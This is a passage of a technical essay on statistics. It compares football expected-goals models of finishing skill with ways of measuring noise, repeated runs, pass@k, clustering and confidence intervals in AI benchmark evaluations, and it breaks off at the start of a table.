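The shrinkage in this example is probably too weak, because Shaw took the 0.3 from the spread of the players' raw ratios, which includes luck. For a player with a total xG of 11, luck alone gives the ratio a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the true differences in skill must be smaller. ElHabr repeated Shaw's analysis with other data and fitted the prior in the same way, getting $a = 9.39$ and $b = 8.93$. With those values, his imaginary player with 6 goals from 2 xG still gets a higher estimate (1.41) than the one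 with 120 goals from 100 xG (1.19). If the true standard deviation were 0.1 around Shaw's mean of 1.06, the estimates would be in the sensible order, at 1.10 and 1.13. Hazard's estimate would drop to 1.13.

How much to shrink therefore depends on how much players really differ, and that is the very thing in dispute.

The result also depends on which group's average the estimates move toward. Shkodran Mustafi, a defender, scored 5 goals from 1.82 xG, and ElHabr's method ranks him third in the league at 1.34. The prior comes from players with at least 50 shots, mostly attackers and midfielders, and Mustafi took only 37. A prior fitted to defenders would probably have lowered his estimate further.

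### Putting the player into the model

Instead of computing xG first and comparing it with goals afterward, an analyst can fit both together. The log-odds of a goal then get an extra term $u$ for whoever took the shot:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_m x_m + u_{\text{player}}$$

The player terms share a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. This prior builds shrinkage into the model by pulling all the terms toward zero, strongly when $\sigma$ is small.

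Marek Kwiatkowski fitted such a model for StatsBomb's *Quantifying Finishing Skill* (2017), using 182,288 non-penalty shots by 3,906 players in the five biggest leagues. Only five of those players had taken more than 500 shots. The players at the top of his list were almost all famous strikers, which is encouraging, but the 75% interval excluded zero for only a handful of players. Lewandowski ranked around 550th, with a 56% probability of being better than average.

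Kwiatkowski set $\sigma$ to 0.1 by hand and admits the choice is arbitrary. When he tried a looser prior, a few unlikely players rose up the list because they had converted a large share of very few chances.

Mahmudlu, Karakuş and colleagues (2025), in *What If They Took the Shot?*, estimated $\sigma$ from data instead. They used 35,700 open-play shots from four leagues in 2015/16 and fitted the model on matches up to the end of February. Their estimate was 0.088, close to Kwiatkowski's guess. If an average player would score a chance with probability 0.100, a finisher one standard deviation better would score it with probability 0.108. But the 95% interval for $\sigma$ runs from 0.004 to 0.205. At the bottom of that range players hardly differ, and at the top the better finisher's probability would be 0.120.

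They then tested how much knowing the shooter's identity improves predictions. On 10,447 shots from later in the season, a constant prediction had a log loss of 0.32946. Using the circumstances of the shot lowered this to 0.26687, and adding the player lowered it to 0.26677. The player's identity contributed less than 0.2% of the total improvement. *Expected by Whom?* (2025) reports a similar result from ice hockey, where a model with both shooter and goaltender skill improved on every measure, though in many cases minimally.

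Small average gains could still hide useful differences between particular players, so Mahmudlu and colleagues compared some directly. They estimated that Olivier Giroud would have scored 0.05 fewer goals than Jamie Vardy from Vardy's 110 shots, with a 95% interval from 4.0 fewer to 3.9 more. This doesn't show that the two finish equally well, because the interval extends to about four goals in either direction, and a difference that large in a season would matter a great deal to a club.

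They also simulated 20 players with known differences in skill and 300 shots each, more than most real players take in several seasons. When two players' chances of scoring differed by more than one percentage point, the model's best guess about which was more likely to score was right 82% of the time. But none of those 1,763 comparisons reached 95% certainty. The comparisons all come from one simulated data set and share the same players, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

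### Looking at where the ball went

All these methods measure a shot's outcome only by whether it went in, so a shot that the goalkeeper barely tips over the bar counts the same as one that lands in the stands. Post-shot xG estimates the probability of a goal after the player has struck the ball, using both the quality of the chance and where in the goal the shot was heading. Shots that miss the goal get zero.

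Stats Perform's *Introducing Expected Goals on Target (xGOT)* gives the example of a Daniel Sturridge goal for Liverpool against Chelsea in 2018. He shot from more than 27 metres, a chance worth 0.03, but the ball was flying into the top corner, and that made it worth 0.58. Adding up these differences over a season gives what Stats Perform, a sports-data company, calls "shooting goals added". It splits GAX in two:

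$$G - \text{xG} = (\text{post-shot xG} - \text{xG}) + (G - \text{post-shot xG})$$

The left-hand bracket comes from how the player struck the ball, and the rest comes from the goalkeeper and from luck after the strike. At one point in the 2018/19 season, Hazard had 8 goals from 3.3 xG, with a post-shot xG of 8.2. Of his surplus of 4.7 goals, 4.9 came from his shooting and −0.2 from what happened afterward. That rules out bad goalkeeping as the explanation, but some of the 4.9 may still be luck, since a player who aims for the middle and slices the ball into the corner gets the same credit as one who aimed for the corner.

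Newer versions reduce some of these errors. The model in Stats Perform's *Enhancing Expected Goals on Target* was trained on over 300,000 shots on target and accounts for deflections, mishits and the goalkeeper's position.

Goalkeepers have lucky seasons too. In 2017/18 David de Gea conceded 28 goals from shots with a post-shot xG of 39.7. With eight games left in the next season, he was only about one goal better than expected.

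More than half of all shots miss the goal, and ordinary post-shot xG doesn't use information about how they missed. Baron, Sandholtz and colleagues (2023) tried to use that information in *Miss It Like Messi*. They modeled the places where shots cross the goal line as a mixture of overlapping distributions, each centered on a spot inside the goal that a player might have aimed at. For every shot, they worked out which distributions it probably came from and gave it the average scoring probability of shots from those distributions. This applies the idea of xG to the strike itself, so a near miss by the top corner gets a fairly high value because the same aim would often have produced a goal.

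They tested the method on 77,315 shots by correlating players' figures in the first and second halves of a season:

| Measure | All players | At least 40 shots |
|---|---|---|
| GAX | 0.035 | −0.025 |
| Post-shot xG minus xG | 0.056 | −0.033 |
| New measure with off-target shots | 0.162 | 0.232 |

The new measure is clearly more repeatable, but it's less clear that it measures finishing skill. Baron and colleagues do not subtract the xG of the chances, so a player may get a high value in both halves by regularly shooting from good positions. Among players with at least 40 shots, the new measure had a correlation of only 0.037 with GAX in the second half.

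### Is the skill large enough to measure?

The best evidence against finishing skill is that a player's finishing in one season barely predicts his finishing in the next. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues found a correlation of 0.12 between a player's goals above expectation in one Premier League season and the next, compared with 0.63 for the number of shots he took relative to what the model expected. On this evidence, a club should pay for players who get into shooting positions. ElHabr found no year-to-year stability in the ratio of goals to xG, with or without shrinkage.

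Kwiatkowski objects to this kind of test in the StatsBomb article because football already has too few shots, and correlating one season with another halves the sample.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that players' finishing skill has a standard deviation of 10%, and that each takes 100 shots a season, worth about 10 expected goals. Skill then gives GAX a standard deviation of about 1 goal, while luck gives it 2.8, as in the table of simulated players. The expected correlation between two seasons is the share of the variance that comes from skill:

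$$\frac{1^2}{1^2 + 2.8^2} \approx 0.11$$

So we should expect a correlation of about 0.1 between seasons if finishing skill is real and roughly as large as Mahmudlu and colleagues estimated. With a correlation that low, one season's GAX is nearly useless for predicting the next, but this doesn't mean that all players finish equally well.

At least one player, Messi, has shown finishing skill beyond reasonable doubt. KU Leuven's *A "Messi vs all" analysis of the xG metric* counts 444 goals by him in 16 Spanish league seasons, from 2,162 attempts worth 339.59 xG. If the xG values were right for him, the probability of scoring that many would be about 1 in 67 billion. Luck can't explain this, even after allowing for the fact that people single out Messi because he scored so much. Errors in the xG model could explain part of the 104-goal surplus, but hardly all of it.

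In a single season, though, even Messi is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good striker. Bajons and Kook calculated rGAX for 728 players in 2015/16, and neither Messi's nor Cristiano Ronaldo's was significantly above zero. The top ten players' values were each significantly above zero when tested individually, but Bajons and Kook did not correct for testing so many players. At the 5% level they used, about 36 of the 728 would appear significantly above zero by luck alone if nobody had any skill.

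The evidence fits a modest spread in finishing skill, perhaps around 10%, with a few players far above the rest. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether estimates this uncertain are useful. Kwiatkowski thinks they are, because a director of football has to sign somebody, and a 75% probability that a striker finishes better than average helps with that choice. Mahmudlu and colleagues want the club to decide first how large an advantage would matter, and then check whether the estimate is precise enough to detect it. For most pairs of strikers the estimate isn't precise enough, so price, age and the number of chances a player gets will usually be better reasons to choose between them.

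## Replacing one pass or fail with a success probability

A striker can't retake a shot, so xG uses similar shots by other players to estimate his chance of scoring. This removes his finishing skill along with his luck. An AI evaluator can run the same model on the same item repeatedly, so the estimate can come from that model's own results. If the model passes seven attempts out of ten, 0.7 is an estimate of its success probability on that item, and it reflects the model's particular strengths and weaknesses.

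Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of one item's success probability. With $K$ attempts the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, or 0.14 here. But errors on different items tend to cancel, so the average over a few hundred items is much more precise than the estimate for any one of them.

### How much repeated runs help

Suppose a model attempts each of $n$ items $K$ times, and its score on an item is the share of attempts it passes. As Miller shows, averaging has no effect on the success probability itself, which is the same in every attempt. The random parts of the attempts are independent and partly cancel, which divides their variance by $K$. The variance of the benchmark score is then

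$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p) + \frac{\operatorname{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right)$$

More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average of $p$ is then 1/2 and the average of $p^2$ is 1/3. This makes the item-sampling part 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and the run-to-run part 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so a single run has a variance of 1/4 per item. With $K$ runs the variance is $(1 + 2/K)/3$ times as large. For a test of 100 such items, the standard errors in percentage points are:

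| Runs | Standard error for these 100 items | Standard error for all items like them | Reduction in variance for all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.0 | – |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5/9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.9 | 2/3 |

An evaluator who cares only about these 100 items can keep reducing the error with more runs for as long as the budget allows. For an evaluator interested in the whole pool, most of the benefit comes from the first few runs. Miller advises choosing $K$ so that the run-to-run part, divided by $K$, is much smaller than the item-sampling part. More runs after that cost money and barely reduce the error for the whole pool.

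Adding new items reduces the standard error more than adding attempts at existing ones. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a fixed total number of attempts. The run-to-run part of the variance is the same however the evaluator divides the attempts among items, while the item-sampling part shrinks with every item added. In the paper's example, the variance between items is five times the variance between attempts at one item. Giving 100 items four attempts each then yields a standard error 68% lower than giving ten items 40 attempts each. Evaluators should add repeated runs once they have used every available item, and many agent benchmarks have fewer than a hundred.

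### Reading the probability off the model

If a model's first token is its answer, an evaluator can read the success probability directly from the model's token probabilities in a single run. In Miller's example, this removes the full two thirds of the variance.

The shortcut fails once a model reasons before answering. Its chance of a right answer is then an average over all the chains of reasoning it might write, and a run produces only one of them. Suppose 60% of the chains lead to the right answer, and the model always assigns 99% probability to the answer it has reached. The correct token then gets a probability of 0.99 in 60% of runs and 0.01 in the rest. The variance of this probability is 0.23, compared with 0.24 for marking the answer right or wrong, because nearly all the luck is in the reasoning that comes before the answer. An agent that edits files and runs programs may have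 no answer token to measure.

Lowering the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either, for the reasons already given. It can also raise the score without any change to the model, which can look like progress. In one of Miller's examples, the score rises from 67% to 75%.

### Ten runs of the same 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run noise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. They tested three models in two scaffolds (the software that carries out a model's commands and returns the results), with each model at its recommended temperature and at temperature zero. They ran each of these twelve configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. An average attempt used about 430,000 tokens and 31 tool calls, which helps explain why most people run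 such a benchmark only once.

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. That range would grow with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent differ by two points or more about a third of the time. A two-point improvement based on one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

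Luck still had a small effect compared with the choice of scaffold. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in the nano-agent scaffold but only 34.9% in the other, R2E-Gym. A success probability therefore applies only to a model in a particular setup, however many times the runs are repeated.

Setting the temperature to zero did not lower the standard deviation for any pairing of model and scaffold. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, it stayed at 1.5 points while the average score fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. The standard deviation rose for some pairings, but an estimate from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter of its value, so these increases may be due to chance.

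Some randomness remains at temperature zero because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order can depend on how a server groups requests. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model outputs, and the model then continues from a different text. In one example, Qwen3-32B attempted a task from the web framework Django twice, and its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens before the wording differed slightly. One run searched a single file and eventually put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

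The results also show roughly how the variance splits. Take DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at its normal temperature, with an average of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the tasks vary independently within a run, the variance of a run's score is the average of $p(1-p)$ divided by the number of tasks. Turning this around gives

$$\operatorname{E}[p(1-p)] \approx 500 \times 0.015^2 \approx 0.113$$

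The total variance of a single pass or fail is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226, and about half of it is run-to-run noise. Averaging over ten runs lowers the standard error of the success rate on these 500 tasks from 1.5 points to 0.5, but the standard error for all similar tasks falls only from 2.1 points to 1.6.

The figure of one half is approximate. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7 points. Anything that affects a whole run, such as an overloaded server, would also break the assumption of independence and make the run-to-run share look too large.

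Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs a fair comparison needs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, nine runs of each agent give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs of each, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. A single run of each agent can be enough to detect a ten-point difference. These numbers apply only to the benchmark's 500 tasks, and repeating those tasks can't establish whether the better agent would also lead on others.

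### One success in k attempts, or k in a row

A benchmark score from single attempts is an estimate of pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. With several attempts per task, an evaluator can also estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all $k$ succeed. If the success probabilities were known, these would be

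$$\text{pass@}k = \operatorname{E}[1-(1-p)^k], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \operatorname{E}[p^k]$$

In practice the evaluator knows only how many of the $m$ attempts at each task were passes. Call that number $c$. The standard estimates, which Bjarnason and colleagues use, consider every way of choosing $k$ of the $m$ attempts. The estimate of pass@k is the share of these choices that contain at least one pass, and the estimate of pass^k is the share that contain only passes, each averaged over the tasks. For a single task, the two shares are

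$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

Here $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $m$. Suppose an agent solves a task in three of ten attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 21 of them contain only failures. The task therefore adds 231/252, or 0.92, to the sum for pass@5. It adds nothing to pass^5, since no choice of five contains only passes. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.3 for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^5$ would give 0.83, but this method underestimates pass@5 on average.

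For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was steadier, with 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

Subtracting 15.5 from 52.9 gives the share of tasks, 37.4%, on which five of DeepSWE-preview's attempts would include both a pass and a fail. This share allows a second estimate of how much of the variance is luck. If $q = p(1-p)$, the chance of a mixed result in five attempts is $5q(1-q)$. Since $q$ is never larger than 1/4, the average of $q$ must lie between 0.374/5 = 0.075 and 0.374/3.75 = 0.100. That is 33% to 44% of the total variance, somewhat less than the half estimated from the standard deviation. The second estimate is probably better, because it does not require tasks to vary independently within a run and it draws on 5,000 separate attempts instead of ten totals. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the two methods agree, with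 26% from the standard deviation and 23% to 31% from the mixed results.

Agents with the same pass@1 can differ widely on the other two measures, depending on how their success probabilities are spread:

| Success probabilities | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 0.9 on half the tasks, 0.3 on the other half | 60% | 92% | 30% |
| 1 on 60% of tasks, 0 on the other 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

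There is a case for using pass@k as the measure of capability, because a model that has solved a problem once evidently can solve it. But pass@k keeps rising with $k$, and no value of $k$ is a natural place to stop. A model that guesses at random on questions with four options has a pass@10 of 94%, and nobody would say that it can answer them. pass^k has the opposite problem, because it falls as $k$ grows. A model that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a pass^100 of only 37%. Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass@k and pass^k as optimistic and pessimistic bounds, but a larger $k$ would move both.

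pass@1 doesn't depend on a choice of $k$, and it is the closest counterpart to the xG of a shot, so it has the best claim to the name. The other two are more useful for deciding how to deploy a model. pass@k matters when something can pick out the successful attempt, as a proof checker does, or when a single success is enough to do harm, as in a red-team attack. A programmer with five patches, one of which works, gets much less than pass@5 suggests unless there are tests to identify the right one. pass^k matters to someone who will rely on the model repeatedly without checking its work.

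Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use these labels differently from some others. In *SaaS-Bench*, which tested agents on 106 professional tasks in business software, pass@3 is the average of the best partial score in three attempts. They report that it was roughly eight points above pass@1 for four models, though no model in their main results completed 4% of the tasks. They take the gain as a sign of unstable execution, which is reasonable. But the best of three scores is higher than their average whenever the scores vary, so the eight points measure how much an agent's results vary. A user would not automatically get that improvement.

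### Consistency as a single number

Mustahsan and colleagues want evaluators to report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) next to accuracy. It is the share of the variance that comes from differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\operatorname{Var}(p) + \operatorname{E}[p(1-p)]}$$

An ICC of 1 means that the model always passes or always fails any given item, and 0 means that all items are equally hard for it. In their main experiments, Mustahsan and colleagues ran models 64 times per question on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions in three levels of difficulty, many of which require tools such as web search. They also used 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77.

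Mustahsan and colleagues argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises. I don't think this follows, because the ICC depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty as well as on how consistent the model is. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-4o with web search got 6.6% right with an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 got 44.2% right with an ICC of 0.63. They conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent, but their figures imply that the variance between attempts at the same question was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-4o was quite consistent because it nearly always failed. Its ICC was low because almost all the questions were too hard for it, so its success rate varied little from one question to another.

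On FRAMES, the rule would cast doubt on a real improvement. GPT-4o with web search scored 63.5% with an ICC of 0.74, and GPT-5 scored 77.3% with an ICC of 0.50. Each score is an average over 3,200 attempts, so run-to-run noise gives the 14-point difference a standard error of only about 0.7 points. GPT-5 was clearly better on those 50 questions, even though its answers varied more. It is less certain how much of the lead would carry over to other questions, but the ICC doesn't measure that.

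Estimates of the ICC from a few runs also tend to be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell steadily from 0.43 with two attempts per question to 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend 8 to 16 attempts per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. Most of the decline occurs because they measure differences between questions by the variance of the observed averages, which still contain some luck. Laurie Shaw's prior for finishing skill was too wide for the same reason. Luck inflates the measured variance between questions by the run-to-run variance divided by the number of attempts, and subtracting that amount would remove most of the decline without any extra runs.

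A related mistake makes error bars too small. One formula in the paper by Mustahsan and colleagues divides by the total number of attempts, as if each were a new question:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)}{nK}}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average score. Miller warns against this, because 64 attempts at one question contain much less information than 64 questions. For GPT-5 on FRAMES the formula gives a standard error of 0.7 points. The confidence interval that Mustahsan and colleagues print for that score is much wider and implies about 4.3 points, so they evidently did not use the formula there.

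### How many runs are behind published scores

A system card is the report that an AI company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Some of these cards now average over several runs. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's card of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 used five trials per score unless it stated otherwise, but took competitors' scores from their own cards without rerunning them. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used between four and sixteen attempts per item on these benchmarks:

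| Benchmark | Items | Attempts per item |
|---|---|---|
| CritPT-Corrected (physics problems) | 71 | 16 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 66 | 10 or 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research tasks) | 70 | 10 or 12 |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 100 | 5 |
| ArXivMath (research mathematics) | 49 | 4 |

On DRACO, a test of research reports, Anthropic had an AI judge grade each response five times. This averages out the judge's inconsistency, but not the luck in how good a response the model happened to write. Averaging out that luck requires running the model several times.

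Even ten attempts per item can leave a lot of uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the standard errors after ten attempts per task are 3.5 to 4.5 points. Anthropic explains that most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, because any given model solves two thirds of them either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. With success probabilities spread like that, even unlimited further attempts could reduce a standard error of 4.5 points only to about 4.2.

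Anthropic's standard errors on Terminal-Bench 4.0 are 1.6 to 2 points, which look too small for a test of 66 tasks. Treating every attempt as a separate task gives 1.6 points for three of the models and 1.9 for the fourth, which matches the published range. If Anthropic calculated the standard errors this way, they understate the uncertainty about how the models would do on other tasks. If half the variance were between tasks, the standard error for Fable 5.1 would be about 4.5 points, and the apparent difference in precision between the two Terminal-Bench tests would largely disappear. For performance on these 66 tasks alone, 1.6 points would be, if anything, too large.

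Run-to-run noise also shrinks as scores approach 100%. The configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Verified averaged between 16% and 64%, but a table in R&D World (2026) puts Fable 5 at 95.0% and Mythos 5 at 95.5%. At 95%, if the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation is at most about 1 point for a single run and 0.4 points for the average of five. The gaps between models have shrunk too, and noise alone could explain the half-point difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

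Anthropic has another explanation for why Fable 5 usually scores slightly below Mythos 5. According to Digital Applied, Fable 5's safeguards sometimes interrupt a task and hand it to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench. Its success rate over repeated runs therefore estimates the success probability of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and the safeguards together.

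## When test items are few and related

AI benchmarks often have more data on an individual competitor than football does, although they seem to have much less overall. Few footballers take more than 50 shots in a season, while an AI agent that attempts SWE-bench Verified once produces 500 results.

In football, a model can learn from many comparable shots by other players. Anzer and Bauer had 105,627 shots, and a striker's next shot will resemble many of them. Some AI benchmarks also have large records. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used the public task-by-task results of 129 agents on SWE-bench Verified, 64,500 results in all. But these are 129 attempts at each of 500 tasks, so they tell us little about a task that no agent has tried, and a new benchmark starts with no results at all.

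New benchmarks also tend to be small. Good items for testing advanced abilities are expensive (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). CUAD, a test of understanding contracts, cost an estimated $2 million for 510 documents, or about $4,000 each. FrontierMath had around 300 problems in early 2025, MLE-bench had 75 machine-learning competitions, and the mathematics contest AIME had 15 questions. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, down from 74 (Snorkel AI, *Terminal-Bench 4.0*). Its maintainers removed two of the eight because every current model they considered had solved them in all five attempts.

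### Groups of similar items

The standard errors so far assume that items are independent draws. Many benchmarks break this assumption because their items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably fail several of the questions about it, so five questions about one passage provide less information than five questions about different passages.

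Let $\rho$ be the correlation between results on two items from the same group. It equals the share of the variance that comes from differences between groups, so it is another intraclass correlation, with groups of items in place of repeated attempts at one item. If one result has variance $\sigma^2$, the total for a group of $m$ items has variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

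The factor in square brackets is called the design effect. The number of items divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise score.

If a test has 100 items, five on each of 20 passages, and items on the same passage have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 100 items then give as much information as about 45 independent ones. At a score of 60%, the standard error is 7.3 points instead of 4.9. Writing five more questions for each passage would double the length of the test but raise the effective sample size only to 54. With 20 passages, the effective sample size can't exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, however many questions are added.

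Even a weak correlation within groups of test items can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. Red-team testers often generate their attack prompts from a modest number of templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, where the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

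An evaluator can allow for groups without knowing $\rho$ by using the clustered standard error that Miller recommends. Apart from a negligible correction, it is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is the score on item $i$ of group $c$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average score. The evaluator subtracts the average from every score, adds up the differences within each group, and squares the totals. When the items in a group succeed or fail together, the differences add up to large totals. When the items are independent, they partly cancel.

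Miller calculated this for Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in ten languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of his ratio gives the effective sample size:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
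| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

On this measure, RACE-H is nearly three times as informative as DROP, though it has about a third as many questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is a more extreme case, with about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a correlation of about 0.9 between questions that share a rule. For a model that scores 75%, accounting for this grouping widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

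Qiu measured the effect directly by drawing many different tests from one large collection. The collection was GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each of its grade-school mathematics templates. Every test had 100 problems, but they came from different numbers of templates:

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | How often the ordinary 95% interval was right |
|---|---|---|
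| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval stayed about equally wide in all four cases, so nothing in it would have warned the evaluator.

Tasks from the same software project have much less in common than variants of one template. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from 12 projects, and Qiu found that differences between projects account for only 3.4% of the variance for a typical agent. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. Spreading the 40 tasks over eight projects gave a slightly smaller standard deviation than choosing them at random.

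The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few groups, because it uses only the groups in the test to estimate how much groups differ. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole projects. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, since there was no other project to compare it with. He then estimated the correlation from agents that had already attempted the benchmark. Intervals widened using that correlation contained the true value 94–95% of the time, and results from three earlier agents worked almost as well as results from ten. Like xG, this method uses other competitors' records to estimate what one competitor's results are too sparse to show.

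Before correcting for groups, an evaluator has to decide whether a repeat of the test would contain different groups. Qiu sorted the problems of a mathematics benchmark, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty. Changes in the mix of subjects and levels from test to test caused a lot of variation in scores. When he fixed the mix, the ordinary confidence interval contained the true score 99% of the time. An evaluator who always wants the same share of algebra should therefore treat that share as part of the test's definition and not correct for it, since it doesn't vary by luck.

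### Causes shared by a whole run

Some causes affect many items in a run at once. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that varied only the computing resources, keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. The share of tasks failing from infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 0.5% with no limits, and the success rate rose by 6 points.

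Up to about three times the specified limits, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and the score barely changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they let the agent use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages, so an agent with unlimited memory is in effect taking an easier test. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times as much raised the score by only 1.5 points.

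*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports a similar result for several models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Removing the limits on time and memory raised scores by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a few tasks that the agents solved reliably once they had enough time.

A permanent memory limit is a test condition that has the same effect on every run, but a server that is busy on some days and idle on others adds luck. Suppose such conditions shift the whole score with a standard deviation of 1 point, on top of 1.5 points of independent run-to-run noise. A single run then has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Averaging ten runs from ten different days reduces this to 0.6. But if all ten runs take place on the same afternoon and share one shift, the standard deviation is still 1.1 points. Adding test items would not reduce the part due to the shared shift. This supports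 Anthropic's advice to spread runs over several days, though the company has only anecdotal evidence that scores vary with the time of day.

Faulty graders cause errors that more runs will not average out. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. One task's tests required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, which the instructions never mentioned. Other tasks broke after release because they relied on websites or software packages that later changed. The researchers repaired the tasks and tested 19 agents on both versions. The agents' ranking stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but some agents moved by up to three places.

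Buchanan and colleagues say in their abstract that accuracy rose by over 10 points. This can't be typical, because the line they fitted through the 19 agents implies a gain of about 4.5 points for an agent that had scored 60%. The two weakest agents scored lower than before. Time limits had larger effects. With more time, a 20-point gap between scaffolds running the same model, GPT-5.4, disappeared.

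An AI judge that misjudges an answer once usually does so again, so repeating its rating helps less than adding an independent one. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested AI judges on VerifyBench, where they decide whether an answer is correct. Ten ratings by one judge were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings. Anthropic's five gradings per response on DRACO may therefore remove much less error than gradings by five different judges would.

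### Intervals for small tests

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. With few items, the approximation can fail badly. If a model passes all 20 items of a test, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval for its capability contains only 100%.

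Bowyer and colleagues tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of tests. With 100 items the usual interval did so in 92.5%, and it did worse on smaller tests. Three alternatives avoid the problem:

- The Wilson interval contains every capability that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that capability instead of from the score.
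- The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses binomial probabilities and is right at least 95% of the time, so it is often wider than necessary.
- The Bayesian interval starts from a prior in which all capabilities from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. After $S$ passes in $N$ items, the updated distribution is $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+N-S)$, and the middle 95% of it is the interval.

For a test of 20 items, these formulas give:

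| Passes | Usual | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
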